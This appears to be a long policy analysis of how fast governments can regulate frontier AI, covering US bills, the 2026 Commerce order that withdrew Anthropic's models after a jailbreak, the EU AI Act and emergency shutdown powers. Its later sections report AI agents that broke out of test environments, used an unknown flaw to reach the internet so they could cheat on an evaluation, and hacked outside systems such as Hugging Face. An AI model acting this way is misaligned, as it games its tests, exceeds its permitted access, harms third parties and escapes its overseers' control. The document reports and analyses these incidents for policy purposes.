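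Drafters have tended to give new offices very short deadlines. A text from the House Science Committee (2026) would have required the Commerce Department to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days. The July FRONTIER Act assigned its implementation to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the bill created this office in a single line of its definitions and made all the required rules due within 180 days.

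Those rules would have had to go through the usual public consultation. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 major rules had taken about four years on average, a period in which METR's measure would double eleven times. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure has had similar delays. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies had to report.

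With private testers, the government would need fewer officials, but few people anywhere can do this work. METR's study of just one company, Anthropic, took eleven weeks. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, so companies and government would compete for the same people.

### Replacing state laws too soon

Preemption could make a slow start more dangerous. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft by Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The July FRONTIER Act was narrower. According to PolicyRisk, it would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting.

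If a law like this overrides state rules on the day the president signs it, some companies could face weaker rules than before while the new federal office hires staff and writes regulations. Under the July timetable, rules were due after six months and developers' safety plans after a year, so this gap could have lasted a year. If the federal rules took as long as those on cyber incidents, the gap would exceed four years, and the June draft's three-year override would have expired before the federal system meant to replace the state laws had started to work. A court could create a similar gap by striking down the new federal duties but leaving the override in place.

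The December bills avoid this danger because none of them would override stronger state laws. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". But the danger could return during negotiations, because many Republicans want preemption in exchange for federal rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were working in September on a draft that would have given Washington that power and also overridden state AI laws. As with the privacy bills, refusing to compromise on preemption could mean no federal law.

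LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed the June draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption of state law and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Congress could also make preemption conditional, so that state rules lapsed only after the federal regulator had published its standards and could apply them.

### Challenges in court

The First Amendment is probably the most serious constitutional obstacle. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before speaking or publishing. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code, and a developer that wanted to publish a model's weights could argue for the same protection. The government would reply that it was regulating what the model does. Another appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2001, when it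 upheld an order against publishing software that unlocked DVDs. The Supreme Court has not decided how either principle applies to AI models.

A 1965 Supreme Court ruling on film censorship could be a particular problem for licensing. The Court held that a state could require approval for films only if the censor decided quickly and had to justify any ban in court. If judges applied that standard to AI, a regulator could not block a model's release for as long as testing took. Licensing would then lose much of its advantage over other kinds of regulation, because the public would no longer be protected while a slow regulator finished its work.

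Using private testers raises a different problem, because Congress cannot simply hand government power to a private organisation. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy, mainly because a federal agency supervised it and made the final decisions. So independent verification organisations could probably test models and make recommendations, but an official would have to make the final decision.

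The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators on private premises, which could lead to challenges under the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. Inspectors have more freedom in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales, but the court has been reluctant to add others. Warrants for routine inspections are fairly easy to get, though judges have rarely had to consider evaluators who stay permanently.

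Congress could probably write a law that answered most of these objections, and an explicit licensing statute would be easier to defend than a new use of an existing power. Federal approval requirements for drugs and aircraft have survived for decades. Delay may be the greater risk, since a judge could suspend the law for a year or more during a lawsuit.

### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

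Aircraft certification shows how an experienced licensing agency copes when the companies know more than it does. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can fly it. The manufacturer agrees with the FAA on which safety rules apply, then uses analysis, ground tests and test flights to show that the aircraft meets them. Major changes to the design need further approval. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve much of the work on its behalf. When it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees working under this arrangement.

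Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in 2012, and the FAA granted it in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down without pilot input. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight, but did not make sure the FAA's key safety engineers understood the change. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

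The FAA also responded badly to the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It had the legal power to ground the aircraft but let them keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded them the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight because bolts were missing, and investigators again faulted both Boeing and the FAA's oversight.

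An AI regulator would start with far less expertise than the FAA had, and so would face even more pressure to rely on the companies. The bills offer some protection. The July FRONTIER Act required testing organisations to show that they were independent of the AI industry, whereas the people who approved Boeing's work were on its payroll. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government employees do the tests. But the FAA delegated because it was short of engineers, and a shortage of evaluators could lead CAISI to delegate too, whatever the statute requires. MCAS also shows why the definition of a substantial modification matters, since the version that caused the crashes was much more powerful than the one Boeing had first described to the FAA.

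Supporters of licensing can reply that this is a harsh way to judge a system that has made flying very safe. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Better engines, pilot training and accident investigation also contributed, but airlines could not have reached that figure with a useless regulator. In medicine, about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, often because the trials show that they are harmful or don't work. A licensing agency can evidently make serious mistakes and still prevent far more harm than it allows.

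The comparison is weaker for the worst AI risks. Aviation became safe over many decades, and investigators learned much of what they know from crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people. Regulators also had time to study each design. The MAX, a new version of a familiar aircraft, took five years to certify, and in five years METR's measure would double about 14 times. An AI regulator would have to decide much faster or keep many models off the market for years. Companies would press Congress for a deadline like the one in OpenAI's plan, after which they could release a model even if testing was unfinished.

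## The June 2026 order that withdrew two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models three days after their release, although Congress had passed no licensing law. The Commerce Department relied on the 2018 law behind its chip controls. Anthropic restored both models on July 1.

### From the executive order to GPT-5.6

President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models on June 2. An earlier version would have given the government 90 days to examine a model before release. The White House postponed the signing over concerns about American competitiveness, and the final version allowed 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies until August 1 to develop a classified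 test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models the order covered. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to those models. This part of the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, a week later. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and fixing software flaws.

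| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells officials about a way round Fable's safeguards |
| June 12 | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce lets a list of organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
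| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |
| July 8 | The government agrees to a broad release of GPT-5.6 |

The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Fortune (2026) reported. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to get Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, relaying Politico's reporting. The AI Daily Brief summarises the two sides' conflicting accounts of those hours. The White House says it acted as a last resort after hours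 of asking, while Anthropic says it received a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on June 12. It threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave foreign nationals access to the two models without a licence, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. The ban applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

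### How an export law stopped a chatbot

BIS, Commerce's export control office, can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export from then on. BIS had used the same kind of letter to restrict exports of Nvidia's chips in 2022. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the June order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order relied partly on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

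The weak point is whether a model that answers a prompt has been "released" to the user. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably has not, because the user sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. BIS itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Its deemed export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions, a process called distillation. But distillation is also a laborious way to reconstruct something the user never received, so the object code exclusion weakens that reply.

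Rozenshtein suggests Commerce could also argue that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to block every answer to every foreigner, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which the two sides disputed.

Commerce's position is also in tension with its own chip controls, which had let Chinese companies rent banned chips abroad because export law has not traditionally covered remote use. In January the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The provisions that Commerce cited also didn't match the order well. One concerns military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals.

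Even if the order was lawful, the same power would not work against many dangerous models. A company that could verify its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Export law gives no obvious way to stop a company's American staff from training a model in an American data centre or using it internally. A letter to a developer also cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

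Anthropic had poor options for an appeal. It could apply for a licence, but only to Commerce, the department that had imposed the requirement. The 2018 law exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so the company would probably have had to convince a court that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. On June 23 a customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued instead, asking a federal court to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never decided whether using a model is an export.

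### What officials knew

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave other models the same tasks, three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but dozens of security practitioners also thought the order was misguided, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

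The government considered the jailbreak much more dangerous. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable. On the calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, officials cited an NSA review of Amazon's findings as proof. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, S&P Global (2026) reported. When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and improved versions of Fable's safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Neither agency's assessment is public, but if Anthropic's account is accurate, either the NSA found something that CAISI did not or officials overruled their own testers.

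Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) who had tested the model, whether other public models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process required for controls on emerging technology. Kessler later confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require such a review.

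### What changed before July 1

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to future models, provide staff and computing power to help test them, and warn it promptly about serious jailbreaks. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown had gone through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

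Nobody outside the talks knows which of these things persuaded the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of June 26 mentioned commitments on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not explain them, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If weaker models could already do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable do, the new classifier gave little protection against hackers. The promise of early access may have been the government's more valuable gain. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, warns that a White House that can delay a release can extract such concessions, and that later ones might serve the public less well.

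### Fast decisions and weak detection

The government was quickest at the steps that needed only a decision and a letter. It acted about a day after Jassy's call, whereas even the Radio Act took 120 days. Between the models' release and the order, the length of task that AI can manage would have grown by less than 2% at METR's rate.

The government did much less well at detection. Government testers and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before its release, but the warning that mattered came from a private company and reached the White House by chance. Officials also had no agreed way to judge how serious it was, and the classified test was not due until August 1, seven weeks after the order.

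The government needed almost no means of enforcement, because Anthropic withdrew the models itself within hours, despite disagreeing with the order. A developer that refused, or moved its model to servers abroad, would have tested state capacity far better. The speed of the letter is also poor evidence that BIS has spare capacity. As of July, the bureau had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

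Of the three tests of quality, the order did well only on whether officials could carry it out. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the order probably did not address the real problem. It also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to fix their software. The ban lasted 18 days. A temporary order should end when the danger does, so the short duration isn't necessarily a failure, but without published criteria nobody can tell whether the ban ended for that reason.

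### De facto licensing

The order affected other companies almost immediately. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did this at the government's request, without a public order from Commerce. OpenAI had planned an open launch and said that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Twelve days after the limited release, the administration let OpenAI release the model widely.

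The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this a licensing regime that is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that usually disagrees with the Center about regulation, reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Kessler's testimony supports them, since he said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the executive order. This is legally compatible with the order's clause on licensing, which limits only what agencies can do under that part of the order, not their other powers, but the distinction hardly matters to a company deciding whether to ignore a request.

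The voluntary framework is still secret. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but had not published it by October 13. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article from that day, listed some of what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

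A defender of these methods can say that they let the government act quickly enough. The executive had a suitable law, used it within a day, and corrected itself in under three weeks, while Congress might take years to repeal a bad statute. The threat of another letter also gives companies a reason to cooperate with a voluntary system that would otherwise depend on goodwill. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that another administration might have acted as this one did.

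In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) calls the episode "vibe policymaking". Officials had no shared measure of risk, so they could not tell a new danger from "an old vulnerability in a more powerful wrapper". By mid-July they had given no official reason for imposing or lifting the restrictions, which leaves future officials and developers with no precedent or standard to follow. Bailey wants a scale of severity with a planned response at each level, and clear rules on who decides, on what evidence, and how a company can contest the decision. Anthropic has proposed a scale that would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on added ability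 if weaker models could do the same work.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic in court since early 2026 over its attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are some evidence against a simple vendetta, but the government made a request to OpenAI, whereas it threatened Anthropic with prosecution. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a new model, or holding back a competitor of a company the president's family had invested in. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but under the present system it could happen without outsiders finding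 out.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, reports that the order also made customers, especially in Europe, doubt whether they can rely on American models for anything essential. Some are considering downloadable models, the most capable of which are Chinese. If many customers switch, the order will have moved them to models that Commerce cannot withdraw and whose safeguards users can remove.

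The critics have the stronger argument, because the order's speed came from an existing law and a company willing to obey, not from secrecy. Congress could create an equally fast emergency power, as some of the December bills would, and still require officials to give reasons within days and let a court review them. Officials may have good reasons to hide the details of a jailbreak or a hacking test, but those reasons do not justify hiding who makes the decision, how a developer can respond to it, or what would end a ban.

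## The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Union's AI Act differs from the June order in almost every way. Officials could not enforce it against a frontier developer until more than five years after it was proposed, but its duties, deadlines and fines are public.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each settle a position on the proposal and then negotiate a common text. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* give most of these dates:

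| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | The Commission proposes the act |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 6, 2022 | The Council settles its position |
| June 14, 2023 | Parliament settles its position, with duties for general-purpose models |
| December 9, 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal after three days of talks |
| June 13, 2024 | Signature |
| August 1, 2024 | The act enters into force |
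| February 2, 2025 | Bans on a few uses of AI begin to apply |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin to apply |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine the developers of those models |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties on high-risk uses begin (originally August 2, 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products begin (originally August 2, 2027) |

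### Rules added halfway through

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and required chatbots to identify themselves. A large language model has no single use, so it did not fit the scheme. The Council settled its position six days after ChatGPT came out and left most questions about general-purpose AI for the Commission to answer later. Parliament added duties for such models to its version the following June. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct. This nearly ended the negotiations, but the deal reached in December kept the duties.

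Under the final text, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as loss of control, and report serious incidents. The act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. The Commission can change the threshold as training methods improve, and can add a model that falls below it.

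ChatGPT is the natural shock to count from, because it did most to push general-purpose models into the act. The shock-to-law time was then 561 days, or about 18 months. The law-to-enforcement time for those models was 780 days, or almost 26 months, which is eight months longer than the wait in the SAFE AI Act. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the two periods together contain

$$\frac{561 + 780}{131} \approx 10.2$$

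doublings, a roughly 1,200-fold increase in the length of task that AI can manage. At the slower rate of 196 days, the increase would be about 115-fold. Both figures overstate the change, since some of the early doublings were easy ones.

The EU signed the AI Act eighteen months after ChatGPT came out, which is fast for a law that followed no disaster. It managed this because a draft already existed. The act took 1,149 days from proposal to signature. If the Commission had started from nothing on the day ChatGPT came out and the process had moved at the same pace, the act would have been signed in January 2026 and enforcement would have begun in March 2028.

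### What had to exist before anyone could enforce it

| | Deadline | What happened | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | August 2, 2025, when the act's chapter on governance began to apply | The Commission created it in January 2024 | 145 in July 2026, including 34 on compliance and 38 on safety |
| Code of practice | May 2, 2025 | Published July 10, 2025 | 13 outside experts, with comments from over 1,000 participants |
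| Technical standards | April 2025, then August 2025 | The first appeared in October 2026 | Outside experts working through European standards bodies |
| National authorities | August 2, 2025 | 9 of 27 countries had named both by June 17, 2026 | Each country decides |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, existed before the act was signed. Setting it up that early was unusual and probably the best decision in the whole process. The office's staff is small, though. The figures in the table come from a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers.

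Accounts of the office's growth differ. At the end of July, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed those posts, and they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. If she is right, the extra staff will arrive months after the powers they are supposed to use take effect. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models because it had only about 35 people on enforcement.

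The code of practice sets out how developers can meet their duties. It came out ten weeks late, only 23 days before the duties began. More than 25 companies, including OpenAI and Google, have signed it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*. Anthropic also signed, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it obeys the act. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

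The worst problems have been with technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the act, so companies with high-risk systems were waiting for the standards. The Commission requested them from two European standards bodies in May 2023, more than a year before the act became law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) records that the bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one that August. The first standard, on quality management, appeared 18 months after the original deadline, and the rest were still under development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points developers of those models to the code of practice, which does not carry the same legal presumption.

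Each of the 27 member states had until August 2, 2025 to name one authority to police AI products on its market and another to approve the private bodies that certify high-risk systems. Most were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Commission's public list had contact points for only eight countries. The Future of Life Institute's count of June 17, 2026 found that nine countries had named both authorities, twelve had made partial progress, and six had named none. At least 18 countries therefore missed the deadline by more than ten months.

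A shortage of people explains part of this. Artur Bogucki, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, told Euronews (2025) that each country had to find staff who understood AI, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and particular industries, while competing with technology companies for them. The gaps also affected rules already in force. From August 2025, national authorities could in principle fine companies for banned uses of AI, but only in countries where an authority existed.

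### The Digital Omnibus

The missing standards and authorities gave opponents of the act a practical argument for delay. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a 2024 report that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies, and national leaders were calling for simpler rules. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes ten "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws at once, to those calls. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules as part of a Digital Omnibus.

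The final law delays the duties on high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, by 16 months, and those on high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, by 12 months. The time from law to enforcement grows from just under 26 months to almost 42 for high-risk uses, and reaches almost 50 for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late arrival of standards and national authorities as the reason. Public bodies missed their deadlines, so legislators postponed the companies' deadlines. The new dates are fixed, so unless legislators change them again, the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready.

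The Omnibus, which postponed the rules, took 231 days from proposal to signature, a fifth of the time the original act took. Parliament approved it on June 16, 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). It took effect on July 27 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*), six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

The Omnibus also strengthened parts of the act. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also gives the AI Office sole supervision of more products that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Its preamble, which isn't binding, says the Commission should give the office enough technical staff. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time.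 She thinks the act regulates too much, but someone who thinks it regulates too little could make the same criticism of the delay.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the Omnibus did not change the powers over general-purpose models that were due on August 2, 2026. Those powers took effect on the date legislators had set two years earlier.

### Agents that escaped their tests

In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reported that the models had used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet so they could cheat on the evaluation they were taking. On July 31 Anthropic said that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect two days later.

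Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that before August the AI Office could only deal with companies informally. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. Since August 2, the office has been able to demand documents and access to models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion, about four times what a year of the maximum daily fines in the July FRONTIER Act would total.

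The office first sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, having judged the documents they had voluntarily provided about the incidents insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed on October 14 that requests had gone out, without naming the companies. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, as well as outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently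 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

By then the powers had been in effect for 124 days, almost long enough for one doubling at METR's rate. The Commission is slower than the Commerce Department was in June partly because it has to build a case that can survive an appeal.

The companies may have a good defence. The act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and both escapes happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. The Commission replies that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life,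 starting with its main training run. On that view, an escape would be evidence that the developer had assessed the risk badly, even if the test itself was exempt.

The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the duties better, since a developer can't reduce the risk of losing control of a model if it only starts considering that risk on release day, but the companies' reading of the exemption is plainer. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act's definition of that phrase seems to describe planned trials, and neither company meant to test its models on outsiders. The companies' argument would be weaker for any model that was already on sale in Europe when it escaped. This could matter a good deal, because Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship.

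Both breaches also came before the Commission could impose fines, although the duties had applied since August 2025. The companies could argue that it can't punish conduct that carried no fine at the time. The Commission would then have to show that they were still neglecting the risk after August 2, when its power to fine began. OpenAI's models also escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report on this incident that the act required. A missing report is much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment, but this incident also came before the Commission could impose fines.

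Even if the Commission wins, its strongest order, withdrawing a model from the European market, may not fit the problem, because it would not affect a test in an American data centre. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, adds that a company can say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators could require developers to keep models off the internet until they have fixed the safety problem.

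### Too slow, or the only one ready?

Critics can point out that almost four years passed between ChatGPT's release and the first day the Commission could fine its developer. China's binding rules for public generative AI services were in force by August 2023, less than nine months after the release, though they mainly covered content and did not apply to internal research. The EU postponed its own rules for high-risk AI systems when they came due. American pressure may weaken its resolve further. President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after the Commission fined Google under a different law in July 2026.

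The other reading is that the EU already had a law when the incidents came, while in Washington they led to new bills. The EU was not alone in having binding powers. California has had a law on frontier developers since January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the Commerce Department had already forced two models off the market. But no other government seems to have had a law that let it demand access to a frontier model and fine the developer a share of its turnover for neglecting the risk of losing control. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

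The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for systems such as hiring software and medical devices, but kept the original date for the duties meant to prevent a model from escaping. The accusation of retreat is mostly about the postponed duties, and people assessed or treated using these systems have reason to be angry about the delay.

Slowness is the fairer criticism. Of the 1,341 days between ChatGPT's release and enforcement, 58% came after the Act was signed. Legislators chose part of that wait by giving companies a year in which the duties applied without penalties. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes it as a period for developers to comply before enforcement began. If the powers had started with the duties in August 2025, the Commission could have demanded access to Mythos instead of asking for months, and could have fined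 OpenAI over the missing report. But in August 2025 the code of practice was three weeks old, and the office had little experience of testing frontier models. To use its powers a year earlier, the EU would have needed to start hiring and drafting earlier, which it could have done as soon as negotiators reached their deal in December 2023.

If judges decide that the research exemption covers these escapes, the act will not cover the stage of development where they happened unless the EU amends it. The Omnibus shows that an amendment could take less than eight months if national governments and Parliament want it as much as they wanted the postponement. METR's measure would double nearly twice in that time.

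## Government powers to shut down an AI system in an emergency

Taking a model off the market does little if the model is misbehaving on its developer's own computers. To stop it, a government would need a shutdown order, which requires a company to slow, stop or switch off an AI system. For the order to work, somebody would have to notice the problem and tell the government. An official would need the legal power to act, the company would have to be able to comply, and someone would have to find any copies running elsewhere.

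Events in 2026 give a rough time for most of these steps:

| What has to happen | How long it took |
|---|---|
| Someone notices | 55 days from the first unauthorised internet access by OpenAI's agents until OpenAI linked them to a break-in at Hugging Face |
| The government hears | Up to 5 days from the start of that break-in for US police, who did not know whose agents were responsible; 10 to 14 weeks for Australia after a similar breach |
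| An official has the power | About a day for the June order against Anthropic, under an export law |
| The company complies | Hours for Anthropic's public models; 3 to 9 days for OpenAI's research models |
| Someone finds the copies | Untested, and nobody can recall a downloaded model |

### How long two breaches went unnoticed

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never meant to release, broke into Hugging Face from July 11 to July 13. The signs went back to May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An agent found a way onto the internet on May 26, and a team inside the company saw activity of this kind late that month. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

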